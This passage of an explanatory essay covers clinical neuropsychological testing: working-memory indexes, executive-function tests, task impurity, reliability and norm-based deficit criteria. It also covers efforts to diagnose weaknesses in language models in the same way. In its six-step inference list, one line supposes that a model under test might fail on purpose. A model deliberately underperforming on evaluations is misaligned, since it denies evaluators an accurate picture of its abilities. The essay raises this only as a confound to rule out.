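# Neuropsychological profiles, working-memory deficits and the diagnosis of weaknesses in language models

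## How a test profile leads to a diagnosis, and why this is tried on language models

Clinical neuropsychologists use a person's behaviour to work out how a brain illness or injury has affected their thinking. Their main tool is a set of standardised tests of language, memory, attention, reasoning and other abilities. The pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses in a person's scores is called a neuropsychological profile. In the past few years, AI researchers have begun giving such tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have often interpreted the scores as clinicians do, treating a low score among normal ones as a sign that a specific ability is impaired.

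### From complaint to conclusion

The following patient is invented, but clinics see many like her. A 38-year-old payroll accountant falls off her bicycle and loses consciousness, and a scan shows bruising of the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Eight months later she is back at work but struggling. She forgets one figure while adding the next, and loses track of the whole calculation when she is interrupted. She says her memory has gone. Her neurologist refers her to a neuropsychologist to find out whether the injury impaired her thinking and whether she can return to full duties.

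Her own account of her symptoms won't settle the question. *Cognitive Symptoms Are Not Associated with Cognitive Performance in Post-Acute mTBI* compared 68 people, six to ten weeks after a mild head injury, with 40 controls, and found that the symptoms people reported were not associated with their test scores. The word "memory" also covers several abilities. *The Complex Clinical Issues Involved in an Athlete's Decision to Retire* describes a professional athlete about a month after his latest concussion. He was average at holding and using information over a few seconds (37th percentile), but scored at the 0.3rd percentile for learning and remembering what he had heard and the 3rd for what he had seen. Two other composite scores on the same memory scale were average, so real profiles can be less clear-cut than the accountant's.

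StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, describes the clinician's fairly standard procedure. She reads the medical records, including scans and medication, and interviews the patient for an hour or two, often talking to the family as well. She then chooses tests that suit the referral question, which can take less than an hour or more than eight. She gives each test exactly as its manual prescribes and compares the scores with norms, the distribution of scores in a reference group of healthy people, usually of the same age. Because nobody tested the accountant before the accident, the clinician also has her read aloud a list of irregularly spelled words. This skill tends to survive a head injury, so it gives a rough estimate of earlier ability, which for the accountant is average.

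The core of the battery is the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which gives four index scores. Healthy people average 100 on each, and about two thirds of them score between 85 and 115.

| Index | What the tests ask for | Her score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Comprehension | Word meanings, general knowledge, what two things have in common | 104 | 61 |
| Perceptual Reasoning | Copying patterns with blocks, completing visual puzzles | 101 | 53 |
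| Processing Speed | Matching and copying symbols against the clock | 94 | 34 |
| Working Memory | Repeating and reordering digits, mental arithmetic | 76 | 5 |

A single total over the same tests would be about 95, which is average, so anyone who saw only that number would send her back to work with no explanation for her trouble.

Before making a diagnosis from the score of 76, the clinician checks that the accountant was trying, using tests that people with real impairments usually pass. She also asks about sleep, pain, mood and hearing. In the tasks behind the low score, she finds that the accountant repeats digits in the order she heard them about as well as most people, but does poorly when she has to reverse or sort them. All this fits the complaint, the scan and the history. In her report to the neurologist, the clinician describes a working-memory deficit, probably due to the injury,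 and recommends a phased return to work, uninterrupted hours for calculation, writing intermediate figures on paper, and a retest in six months.

In a clinician's report, a "deficit" is performance low enough, against a stated comparison, for someone to attribute it to an impaired ability. The clinician measures the low score but has to infer the impairment, and spends most of the working day on that inference.

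### Working memory and executive functions

Working memory is the capacity to hold a small amount of information for a short time and operate on it. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, calls it the system that "holds information in mind while thinking". He and Graham Hitch arrived at the modern concept in the early 1970s after a surprising experimental result. In the leading theory of the time, a single short-term store handled both remembering and reasoning. Baddeley and Hitch had students repeat strings of up to eight digits aloud while solving reasoning problems. Eight digits is about as many as most people can hold, so a single store should have had no capacity left and the students' reasoning should have broken down. The students slowed down by about half, but their error rate stayed near 5%.

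Baddeley and Hitch replaced the single store with three parts. The phonological loop keeps speech sounds available by silently repeating them. The visuospatial sketchpad does a similar job for images and locations. The central executive directs attention and controls what is done with the material. In 2000 Baddeley added the episodic buffer, which combines sounds, images and meanings into one episode and connects them with long-term memory. On this model, the accountant's phonological loop works fairly well, since she can repeat digits, so the central executive is the suspected source of her difficulties.

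A simpler division, which applies across these parts, is between maintenance (keeping information available) and manipulation (changing or using it). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses this division to describe what a memory test requires of a language model. This division suits models better than loops and sketchpads do, because it describes the task and makes no claim about the model's internal mechanism.

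Executive functions are the control processes that steer thinking toward a goal. A common scheme includes three. Updating replaces old contents of working memory with new ones, as when someone keeps a running total. Inhibition suppresses a habitual response, such as reading a word when the task is to name the colour of its ink. Switching moves from one rule to another when the first stops working.

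Working memory and executive function overlap, and sources disagree about which includes the other. *Neurocognitive Domains and Neuropsychological Testing* (Gary, Richey and colleagues) reproduces the domains of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5-TR, which lists working memory as one part of executive function. Baddeley instead treats an executive as one part of working memory. Poor performance at reordering digits can therefore be classed under either heading, and a claim that a person or model has "an executive deficit" means little unless we know which task it is based on.

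### What a language model has in place of a memory

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Training on a huge body of text sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that the computation depends on. Ordinary use, including conversation, doesn't change the weights.

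Everything the model has to go on, apart from what training left in the weights, is therefore in the context window: the text it can read at once when it produces its next word. Haznitrama and colleagues call the models "stateless" for this reason. To give them a test with many turns, they had to supply the history of earlier moves each time. (Software often keeps intermediate results to save time, but the same text would reproduce them.)

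The model uses earlier text through an operation called attention, which works like a lookup. At each position the network computes a list of numbers, the query $q$, which encodes what would be useful there. Every earlier position $j$ offers a key $k_j$, which works as a label, and a value $v_j$, which is the content. The network compares the query with all the keys and returns a blend of the values, with the best matches weighted most:

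$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. A large model performs many such lookups in parallel in each layer. Nothing in the formula makes a digit fade with time, as it does in the memory of a person who hears it once. But if several earlier entries have similar keys, the blend may still contain the wrong one.

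Reasoning models are language models whose training leads them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps stay in the context window, where the model can look them up later. The nearest human equivalent is an accountant working with her figures on paper, which a clinician would take away to test her working memory.

### Why evaluators want more than a total

People who test language models usually report a percentage correct on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. These totals are a poor guide because models are "jagged", meaning that they do expert work and then fail at something a beginner would get right. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, prompted three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess endings in which White mates in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of sound code, with a board and draggable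 pieces. Most of the failures came from the chess positions, which were often illegal. In one, Black was already in check with White to play, although the program had loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. Mineault and colleagues expected newer models to fix this fault, but they complain that nobody could have predicted it from the models' general level.

They also looked at how success falls off as software tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a person would need. Let $t_{50}$ be the length at which a model succeeds half the time and $t_{80}$ the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant throughout a task, success would decay exponentially with length and the ratio $t_{80}/t_{50}$ would be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, $t_{50}$ grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of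 240, while the ratio stayed at about 0.2, compared with 0.04 for people. Workers who notice their mistakes and recover would be expected to have a low ratio, so Mineault and colleagues see a lasting gap in self-monitoring between models and people. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length would also lower the ratio, so the ratio alone isn't proof of this.

A total score can also hide opposite results within a single test. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave digit-span tests to 54 models whose weights anyone can download. The models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to repeat three digits in reverse, the models were correct 61% of the time and people 96%.

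Microsoft's *ADeLe* argues that ordinary benchmarks neither explain a model's failures nor reliably predict its results on new tasks. Its method instead builds a profile by rating tasks by the abilities they demand and models by the demands they can meet. The underlying paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), says evaluators need both to understand where a system fails and to anticipate where it will work. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a procedure close to the clinician's. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and executive functions, and want tasks that isolate each one "in order to precisely diagnose model weaknesses". A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tasks, and the profile would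 show what share of them the system beats on each faculty.

Some of this borrowing is hasty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the word "amnesia" for systems that cannot go on learning after training. But amnesia is the loss of an ability the patient once had, and these models were never able to learn from their conversations. Mineault and colleagues attribute the chess failure to weak metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and, a few lines later, to low cognitive flexibility. Either might be right, but a clinician with two possible explanations for a single anecdote would start testing.

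Profiles of models may also be less individual than those of patients. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for a set of AI systems. Language, factual knowledge and social cognition were among the strongest, and planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things out of sight still exist) were among the weakest. This order was largely the same for every system, and the systems differed mainly in overall level. The accountant's profile is informative because most people's profiles look different from hers. If nearly all models have the same dips, a dip may reflect how companies build such systems, or how the tests work, more than anything specific to the model being tested.

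### The inference in six steps

The clinician's reasoning from a score of 76 to a recommendation has six steps, and a diagnosis of a language model needs a counterpart to each.

1. The test taps the ability. Reordering digits has to depend on working memory in the accountant, and the typed version has to depend on the same thing in a model.
2. The score is low against a fair comparison. The accountant has healthy people of her age. For a model, somebody has to choose between people, other models and its own earlier versions.
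3. The pattern isolates that ability. Average vocabulary and visual reasoning make a general decline unlikely in the accountant. The normal scores do as much of the work here as the low one.
4. Other causes are out of the running. For a patient these include poor effort, pain, low mood and bad hearing. A model may have misread the instructions, run out of room for its answer, or failed on purpose.
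5. The deficit has a traceable cause. The accountant has bruised frontal lobes. In a model the cause might be a component of the network or a gap in the training data.
6. The result predicts failures and guides repair. The clinician expects trouble with interrupted calculations and not with reading contracts, and she recommends paper. A model's profile should likewise tell its users which jobs to withhold and its developers what to change.

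The order matters because an early mistake affects the later steps. If reordering typed digits mostly tested how a model splits text into tokens, a low score would still be correct. Researchers could compare it with human norms and even find the component responsible, but they would be wrong to diagnose a working-memory deficit.

Few evaluators attempt all six. Burnell and colleagues deliberately describe what a system can do and take no position on how it does it, which leaves the cause of a failure open. They still expect cognitive tests, used alongside trials of the system in the actual job, to help explain failures and guide improvements. Evaluators can predict performance from a stable pattern of scores without knowing its cause. It is harder to fix a model without knowing the cause, since two models with the same low score may need different changes.

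## What working-memory and executive tests measure in patients

The accountant's score of 76 supports a diagnosis only if the tasks behind it depend on working memory. In these tasks, a clinician reads out digits, turns over cards or times the patient drawing a pencil line. A patient can fail most of them for several reasons, and psychologists still disagree about which abilities some of them involve.

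### Digit span and the working-memory index

In digit span, the clinician reads out digits at about one per second and the patient repeats them in a specified order. For the string 5-1-8-3, the correct answer is 5-1-8-3 in the forward version, 3-8-1-5 in the backward version, and 1-3-5-8 in the sequencing version, which requires ascending order. Forward span mainly requires maintenance, while the other two also require manipulation.

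Under the scoring rules on the record form *Digit Span* (2021), the patient gets a point for each string repeated correctly. There are two strings at each length, and the clinician stops when the patient fails both. Someone who repeats both strings at every length from two to five digits, one of the two at six and neither at seven gets 9 points and has a longest span of six. The clinician then converts the points into a scaled score for the patient's age, on which healthy people average 10 with a standard deviation of 3.

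Biundo, Bezdicek and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 tests in *Attention/Working Memory and Executive Function in Parkinson's Disease* and recommended eight, including digit span. Digit span takes five to ten minutes and needs no hand movements, which matters with patients who have a tremor. Biundo and colleagues also note that people who fail early hear fewer strings, so total scores are skewed and vary a great deal, which may hide mild impairments.

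The accountant took the fourth edition of the Wechsler scale, in which the working-memory index combines digit span with mental arithmetic. *Measurement of Working Memory on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* examined that combination in 605 students seeking disability accommodations from their colleges. Their scores were lowest on arithmetic, and the index differed significantly depending on which subtests were included. A student who never learned to calculate well can therefore get a low working-memory index for that reason alone. The accountant runs a payroll, so this probably doesn't explain the index of 76, but the clinician couldn't tell that from the score alone.

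The current, fifth edition of the WAIS, published in 2024, changed which subtests make up the working-memory index. According to Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5*, the index now consists of Digit Sequencing and Running Digits, and arithmetic belongs to fluid reasoning. In a running-span task, the patient listens to a list of unknown length and recalls only the last few items, so she has to keep adding the newest item and dropping the oldest.

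Forward and backward span remain available as extra tests outside the main index. Pearson's *Ancillary Index Scores* groups the spoken tasks into two further scores. The registration score combines forward span with Running Digits, and the manipulation score combines sequencing, backward span and a task that mixes letters with numbers. The accountant, who can repeat digits but not rearrange them, would probably show a gap between these two scores that would not be visible in a single index. An index of 76 on the new edition would also not mean quite what it meant on the old one.

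### Operation span and n-back

Researchers often prefer harder tests than digit span, such as "complex span" tests, which interrupt the memorising with a second task. In the version of operation span used in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), students saw a sum such as "(2 × 3) + 1 = 8", read it aloud and said whether it was correct. A word such as "lamp" then appeared for three quarters of a second, and the next sum followed immediately. After two to five of these pairs, students had to recall the words. The score was the number of words recalled out of 56, and the average was 43. The sums, which didn't count towards the score, were there to occupy the attention that students would otherwise have spent rehearsing the words.

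In an n-back task, the person sees a long series of items and decides whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. If *n* is three, the second T in T, M, R, T is a match. In T, M, R, M, the second M is a lure, because M appeared recently but two places back instead of three. The person has to keep the last three letters in order and replace the oldest at every step. Unlike operation span, the task requires only recognition, so a vague sense of having just seen a letter is often enough for a correct answer. Researchers include lures to catch people who rely on that sense. Most studies score the share of correct answers, but some count only correctly spotted matches, subtract false alarms or use response times.

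### Card sorting, Stroop and Trail Making

The other common tests are meant to measure executive functions. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the patient matches cards one by one to four reference cards that differ in colour, shape and number. A card with two red crosses could go with the red card, the card with two shapes or the card with crosses. The examiner doesn't tell the patient the rule, only whether each choice was right or wrong, and changes the rule without warning once she has sorted correctly for a while.

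A perseverative error is a card sorted by the old rule after feedback has shown that the rule no longer applies. The standard test can produce at least ten different scores, but clinicians mostly use the number of perseverative errors and the number of rules the patient completed. Perseverative errors aren't in themselves a sign of illness. In their version of the test, Miyake and colleagues gave healthy students three seconds per card and changed the rule after eight correct sorts in a row. The students made an average of 32 perseverative errors over up to 288 cards.

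The Stroop test measures inhibition. The patient sees the word "green" in red ink and has to say "red". In the short Victoria version, she names the colours of dots on the first card, of ordinary words on the second, and of conflicting colour words on the third. The clinician records the extra time and errors on the third card compared with the first.

Trail Making is a pencil-and-paper test of switching. In Part A the patient draws a line through circles numbered 1 to 25, as fast as she can. In Part B she alternates between numbers and letters: 1, A, 2, B, 3, C. Clinicians often subtract the time for Part A from the time for Part B. Both parts also depend on visual search and quick hand movements, so Biundo and colleagues warn against taking a slow time at face value in patients with severe tremor.

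### What a subtraction assumes

The Stroop and Trail Making scores follow the same reasoning. Naming the ink of a conflicting word takes everything that naming a dot takes (seeing the colour, finding its name, saying it) plus the work of suppressing the word. If the two parts simply add up, subtraction isolates the second:

$$T_{\text{conflict}} - T_{\text{dots}} = (t_{\text{naming}} + t_{\text{inhibition}}) - t_{\text{naming}} = t_{\text{inhibition}}$$

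Subtracting the time to name a dot's color from the time to name a conflicting word's ink color isolates inhibition only if the conflict adds a fixed amount of time and leaves the naming itself unchanged. Brain illnesses often slow people down on everything, which breaks this assumption. If a healthy man needs 600 milliseconds for a dot and 750 for a conflicting word, a patient who takes exactly twice as long over everything needs 1,200 and 1,500. The patient's Stroop interference score is then 300 milliseconds, double the healthy man's, although his inhibition is not specifically impaired. The ratio of the two times is 1.25 for both men. Some clinicians use ratios for this reason, but a ratio assumes that slowing multiplies the time for every stage equally.

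Subtracting one digit span score from another can give perverse results. *Changes in executive functions and self-efficacy*, a study of walking speed in older women, subtracted the backward score from the forward score and used the difference as an index of the central executive, with a small difference counting as good. If two women both score 6 backward, but one scores 7 forward and the other 12, the second gets the worse executive score even though she is better at repeating digits and just as good at reversing them.

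The trial protocol *Herbal Medicines for Post-Acute Sequelae (Fatigue or Cognitive Dysfunction) of SARS-CoV-2 Infection* classifies working memory as abnormal when forward span exceeds backward span by more than five digits. By that rule, someone who can repeat five digits but cannot reverse even two has normal working memory. Looking at both scores is safer than relying on the difference alone.

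Researchers usually measure updating without subtraction. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* objects that the scores then mix the ability to replace items with the capacity to hold them. However, subtraction can distort the scores.

### Task impurity and the structure of executive functions

Every test draws on abilities other than the one it is meant to measure, a problem psychologists call task impurity. Executive tests are especially prone to it because control processes act on other mental processes. A person has to be able to read in order to inhibit reading, and has to know the alphabet in order to switch between letters and numbers. Miyake and colleagues left a colour-blind student out of their main analysis because the student had great difficulty with the Stroop task for reasons unrelated to inhibition. They conclude that a low score on one executive test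 does not necessarily mean impaired executive functioning.

The labels given to tests can also mislead. Psychologists often describe the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs, as a planning test. Miyake and colleagues found that inhibition best predicted students' performance on it. In 68% of cases, the first wrong move came where the correct move blocked a peg the student would need later, and in 55% it came where the correct move took a disc away from its final position (a move could do both). The students seem to have made errors by choosing moves that looked right, and most may have planned very little.

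To get around impurity, Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students nine fairly simple tasks, three each for updating, inhibition and shifting (their word for switching). They then estimated what the three tasks in each group had in common. Statisticians call such a shared component a latent factor. For a task $x_i$ that belongs to a factor $F$,

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$$

where the loading $\lambda_i$ expresses how strongly the task depends on the factor, and $e_i$ contains everything else, including colour vision, luck and arithmetic. The three inhibition tasks were Stroop, looking away from a flash, and holding back a response at a tone. These have little in common apart from the need to stop oneself, so the factor should be purer than any of its tasks.

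Individual tasks correlated weakly with one another, at .34 or less, while the factors correlated more strongly, from .42 for shifting and inhibition to .63 for updating and inhibition. These findings are compatible because the expected correlation between two tasks from different factors is the product of their loadings and the correlation between the factors. With loadings of .5 and a factor correlation of .6, it is .5 × .5 × .6, or .15.

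A model with three correlated executive abilities fitted the data significantly better than a model with a single ability or one with three unrelated abilities. Miyake and colleagues therefore describe executive functions as both united and diverse. Some of the evidence for diversity was weak. Treating updating and inhibition as the same ability worsened the fit statistic by 4.00, just above the 3.84 threshold for significance, and the plausible range for their correlation was .30 to .96.

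For a clinician, the loadings matter more than the number of factors. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* gives a range of .40 to .71 for this line of research. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor explains, so executive function accounts for between 16% and 50% of the variation on a typical task. The link was weaker for card sorting, which clearly depended on only one of the three functions, shifting. The coefficient was .38, which corresponds to about 14% of the differences in perseverative errors among these students, so a patient's score on one such test mostly reflects other things.

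Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, describe a revised model with one common factor that influences all nine tasks, plus a specific factor for updating and another for shifting. Inhibition no longer has its own factor, because the common factor leaves nothing for one to explain. In this model, "an inhibition deficit" is hard to distinguish from a general weakness in executive control.

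The revised model may not be stable either. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and Rast (2018) reviewed 46 samples with 9,756 people. They also simulated 5,000 samples from published correlations and fitted seven models to them. The model with a common factor did best among adults, but it met the usual standards of fit in only 41–42% of the samples. In children, a single-factor model did best. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured well-fitting models from studies that were too small to support them.

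*The common factor of executive functions* raises a more radical objection, arguing that the common factor "measures nothing but speed of information uptake". If so, many executive deficits would really be slow information uptake. The accountant's average Processing Speed score is some evidence against that in her case, though the test had her copy symbols rather than make decisions under conflict.

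### Two tests of working memory that barely agree

Scores on operation span and n-back correlate only weakly, although both tasks require a person to store items while doing something with them. *About the Distinction between Working Memory and Short-Term Memory* lists both as working-memory tasks and digit span as a short-term memory task. *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory* (Redick and Lindsey, 2013) pooled 20 samples and found a correlation of .20 between n-back and complex span tasks such as operation span, which means that they share about 4% of their variance.

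Simple span tasks such as digit span correlated with n-back at .25, no more weakly than complex span did. Backward digit span correlated with n-back at .31 and forward span at .16. The difference supports the usual view that reversing digits adds a working-memory demand, although Redick and Lindsey cite studies in which forward and backward span measured largely the same processes in young adults. Consistent with the weak correlations, people who practise n-back improve on other n-back tasks but, in most studies, not on complex span.

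Redick and Lindsey concluded that researchers can't use the two interchangeably. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *A task is a task is a task*, accepted the correlation but disputed what it meant for the concept of working memory. They gave nine working-memory tasks to 101 younger and 103 older adults. In the younger group, one complex span task and one n-back task correlated at .09. Random error couldn't explain such a low figure, since both tasks were fairly reliable. The standard correction for error divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

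$$\frac{.09}{\sqrt{.71 \times .92}} \approx .11$$

The tasks differed because each made its own demands, such as counting quickly, judging sentences or relying on familiarity. Schmiedek and colleagues combined several tasks into factors to remove those influences. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, a tutorial, reports that the complex-span factor and the n-back factor then correlated at .69. A general working-memory factor above them explained 71% of the differences in reasoning among the younger adults.

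The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Several tests together can measure something that can reasonably be called working memory, but a single test measures it badly. Researchers who compare groups can average over tasks. A clinician with an hour and a tired patient may only be able to give one or two tests, and she can't assume that a patient with a low n-back score would also have scored low on a span test.

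### The reliability paradox

Even a pure test is useless for diagnosis if it ranks people differently each time they take it. One would expect the Stroop test to do well here, because its effect is among the most dependable in psychology: practically every group of literate people is slower on conflicting words. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed why that kind of dependability doesn't help. They had two groups of students do several such tasks twice, three weeks apart, and calculated how consistently each score ranked them:

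$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance between sessions} + \text{error variance}}$$

An experimenter wants everyone to show the effect to a similar degree, which makes the variance between people small. Reliability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between people, so a task that works well in experiments can be poor at telling people apart.

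Besides the Stroop task, the students did a flanker task, in which they reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. A reliability of .8 is a common standard for clinical use.

| Score | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, word and colour match | .77 | .72 |
| Stroop, word and colour conflict | .67 | .70 |
| Stroop cost (conflict minus match) | .60 | .66 |
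| Flanker, arrows match | .74 | .69 |
| Flanker, arrows conflict | .66 | .62 |
| Flanker cost (conflict minus match) | .40 | .57 |

In every case the difference was less reliable than the two times it came from. The raw times are fairly consistent because some people are generally faster than others. Subtraction removes general speed, as intended, but it combines the random errors of both times. If the true difference varies between people with variance $c$, and each time has error variance $e$, the reliability of the measured difference is $c/(c+2e)$. With $c = 40$ and $e = 30$ it is .40. This problem affects even a single Stroop score in a clinician's report, and it arises again when two scores in a patient's profile are compared.

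Hedge and colleagues also found that Stroop and flanker effects, which researchers use as measures of the same kind of control, correlated at .14, or .25 after correction for unreliability. Two tasks that required people to withhold a key press correlated at .52, or .90 after correction. "Inhibition" may well cover more than one ability, so a patient who does badly on Stroop might have no difficulty stopping a movement.

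The reliability paradox has limits. *On the reliability of behavioral measures of cognitive control* reports that the Stroop effect often has a reliability between .80 and .90 when researchers compare two halves of the same session. This is easier to achieve than reliability on a retest three weeks later, but it shows that the score isn't just noise. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that tasks redesigned to push people to process the conflicting information gave reliable scores for individuals in under 100 trials.

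Hedge's participants were also healthy students, who differ from one another less than patients differ from healthy people, so a test that can't rank students may still detect a serious impairment. Biundo and colleagues rate the retest reliability of the Victoria Stroop as good.

### What the tests detect in patients

Clinicians use these tests to diagnose an illness, follow its course and see whether treatment helps. For example, doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease from its effects on movement and then need to know whether cognition is declining too. According to Biundo and colleagues, backward digit span distinguishes between patients with normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, whether or not their medication is working at the time of the test. Poor Stroop and Trail Making results predict which patients will develop mild impairment or dementia.

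They rate card sorting as more sensitive than specific, meaning that it is better at detecting impaired people than at correctly passing unimpaired ones. In Parkinson's disease, some false alarms may come from the movement symptoms, since card-sorting results vary with the severity of those symptoms and with medication. Trail Making scores differ so much between people that it is difficult to tell whether an individual patient has changed.

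Working-memory and executive problems also occur in many other conditions. Redick and Lindsey cite reviews that found deficits on both complex span and n-back tasks in schizophrenia, and others that found the same in normal ageing. By contrast, Friedman and Robbins describe work by John Duncan and colleagues in which head-injured patients' scores on different frontal-lobe tests hardly correlated. These patients shared "goal neglect", meaning that they disregarded a task requirement they knew about. A head-injured patient like the accountant could therefore do badly on one executive test and well on the next.

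A reliable difference between groups isn't enough to diagnose an individual. Suppose an illness lowers the average working-memory index by 15 points, a full standard deviation, which psychologists would call a large effect. If both groups follow a normal curve, a cut-off at the accountant's 76 would detect about 27% of patients and wrongly flag about 5% of healthy people. Raising the cut-off to 92.5, halfway between the two averages, would detect 69% of patients but also flag 31% of healthy people. If a second illness lowers the index by the same 15 points, no cut-off can distinguish the two illnesses. This is why clinicians can't diagnose ADHD, schizophrenia, dementia or the effects of a head injury from a low index alone.

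A normal score can also be misleading. Baddeley recalls that he and Elizabeth Warrington tested a woman with dense amnesia who was said to forget things as soon as anyone interrupted her. They found that she forgot over short intervals at the normal rate. Baddeley also describes patients with left-hemisphere damage who could repeat only about two digits, although their language and long-term memory seemed normal.

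One of them, known as PV, lived with few obvious difficulties after a stroke. Baddeley and his colleagues found that she learned pairs of words in Italian, her own language, as quickly as healthy people did, but failed to learn any of eight Russian words paired with their Italian translations. Her very low digit span had revealed a real and specific deficit, but researchers needed further experiments to find out what that deficit predicted.

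Psychiatric research often skips such follow-up. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* criticises studies that draw conclusions about executive function in general from one task, so that a poor card-sorting score is read as "executive dysfunction". It also criticises studies that treat every task as a separate ability, so that a patient who fails five overlapping tests seems to have five deficits.

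### Card sorting and the frontal lobes

As a group, patients with frontal-lobe injuries tend to perform badly on card sorting and to persist with rules that no longer work, and many clinicians have treated the task as a test of frontal-lobe damage. To locate damage, however, the test would also need to give normal results when the damage is elsewhere.

Card sorting doesn't meet that requirement. Miyake and colleagues cite studies of patients with frontal damage who had no trouble with frontal-lobe tests, and of patients with damage elsewhere who were severely impaired on them. For example, they mention that damage towards the back of the left hemisphere can impair the phonological loop. A person who can't keep repeating "colour, colour" to herself may lose track of the current rule and fall back on the old one. Her perseverative errors would look like a failure to switch rules, even though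 they happened because she couldn't keep the current rule in mind.

Results pooled across studies also support using card sorting to detect cognitive impairment, but not to locate it in the frontal lobes. Biundo and colleagues report that meta-analyses and reviews found the test very sensitive to cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease. That disease disrupts circuits between the frontal lobes and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, so a patient can fail the test without injury to the frontal lobes themselves.

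The frontal lobes also have no single function that one test could measure. Friedman and Robbins summarise research on many patients with frontal injuries. Damage to the upper middle part slowed responses, damage on the right side impaired the checking of one's own performance, and damage on the left made it harder to set up a new task. The accountant might have sorted cards badly or well, depending on where her bruises were. Her clinician knows from the scan that her frontal lobes are injured. A poor card-sorting score would have been consistent with that injury but could not have revealed it.

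## When a low score counts as a deficit

The accountant's working-memory index of 76 is low only compared with other people's scores. Whether it amounts to a deficit depends on who those people are, how many there are, what she could do before the accident, and how many other tests she took.

### Norms and standard scores

To compare a patient's raw score $x$ with the norms, the clinician expresses it as a distance from the healthy group's mean $M$, in units of that group's standard deviation $SD$:

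$$z = \frac{x - M}{SD}$$

Publishers convert $z$ to various scales. An index score is $100 + 15z$, a T-score is $50 + 10z$, and the scaled score for a single subtest is $10 + 3z$. The accountant's index score of 76 corresponds to a $z$ of −1.6, a T-score of 34 and a scaled score of about 5.

Percentiles are not evenly spaced. A fall in standard score from 100 to 90 takes a person from the 50th percentile to the 25th, while a fall from 76 to 66 takes them only from the 5th to the 1st. A profile drawn in percentiles therefore exaggerates small differences near the average and hides large ones at the bottom.

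Norms also have to suit the patient. A reaction time that suggests brain damage in a young adult may be ordinary in a healthy 85-year-old, just as a professor's score may suggest mild impairment but be ordinary for someone who left school early. Traditional manuals print separate tables for each group, but each extra variable leaves fewer people in each group. *Multivariate normative comparisons using an aggregated database* (Agelink van Rentergem, Murre and Huizenga, 2017) describes the increasingly common alternative of predicting each person's score from age, gender and education with a regression equation. If each year of age lowers the expected score by 0.125 points, a patient who is 40 years older than average should score 5 points lower, and the clinician measures how far the patient's actual score is from that prediction.

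The norms don't determine where "low" begins. Mistridis, Egli and colleagues (2015), in *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults*, point out that there is no universally accepted criterion for cognitive impairment. The usual recommended cutoff for mild cognitive impairment, a decline that may precede dementia, is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, but other guidelines range from 1 to 2. On an index scale, cutoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations fall at 85, 77.5 and 70, so the accountant's score of 76 counts as impaired under the first two but not the third.

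### One patient and twenty controls

Many experimental tests have no published norms, so researchers compare the patient with a small control group of their own. If they treat the group's mean and standard deviation as exact, the patient will look more unusual than the data justify. The psychologists John Crawford and David Howell proposed a correction in 1998:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

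Here $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ controls' scores, and the researcher looks up the result in the t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The square root accounts for two sources of variation. A new healthy person's score varies around the true mean with variance $s^2$, and the controls' average varies around it with variance $s^2/n$. The t-distribution has thicker tails than the normal curve, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$.

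Suppose a patient scores 70, and 20 controls have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The naive calculation gives a $z$ of −2 and an estimate that 2.3% of healthy people would score lower. With the correction, the denominator is 15 × √1.05, or 15.37, so $t$ is about −1.95, and on 19 degrees of freedom the estimate rises to 3.3%. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the score counts as a deficit under the naive method (4.6%) but not under the corrected one (6.6%). With only five controls and the same patient score, mean and standard deviation, $t$ would be −1.83 and the estimate 7.1%.

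The correction accounts only for chance variation in which controls were sampled. It doesn't adjust for differences in age or schooling between the controls and the patient. It also assumes that the controls were sampled independently from the healthy population, but five siblings would provide less information than five unrelated people.

### Lost abilities and abilities never acquired

Norms can't show how far an injury has lowered a person's abilities from their earlier level. The clinician estimated the accountant's earlier level from how well she read irregular words. Vocabulary can also be used to make this estimate.

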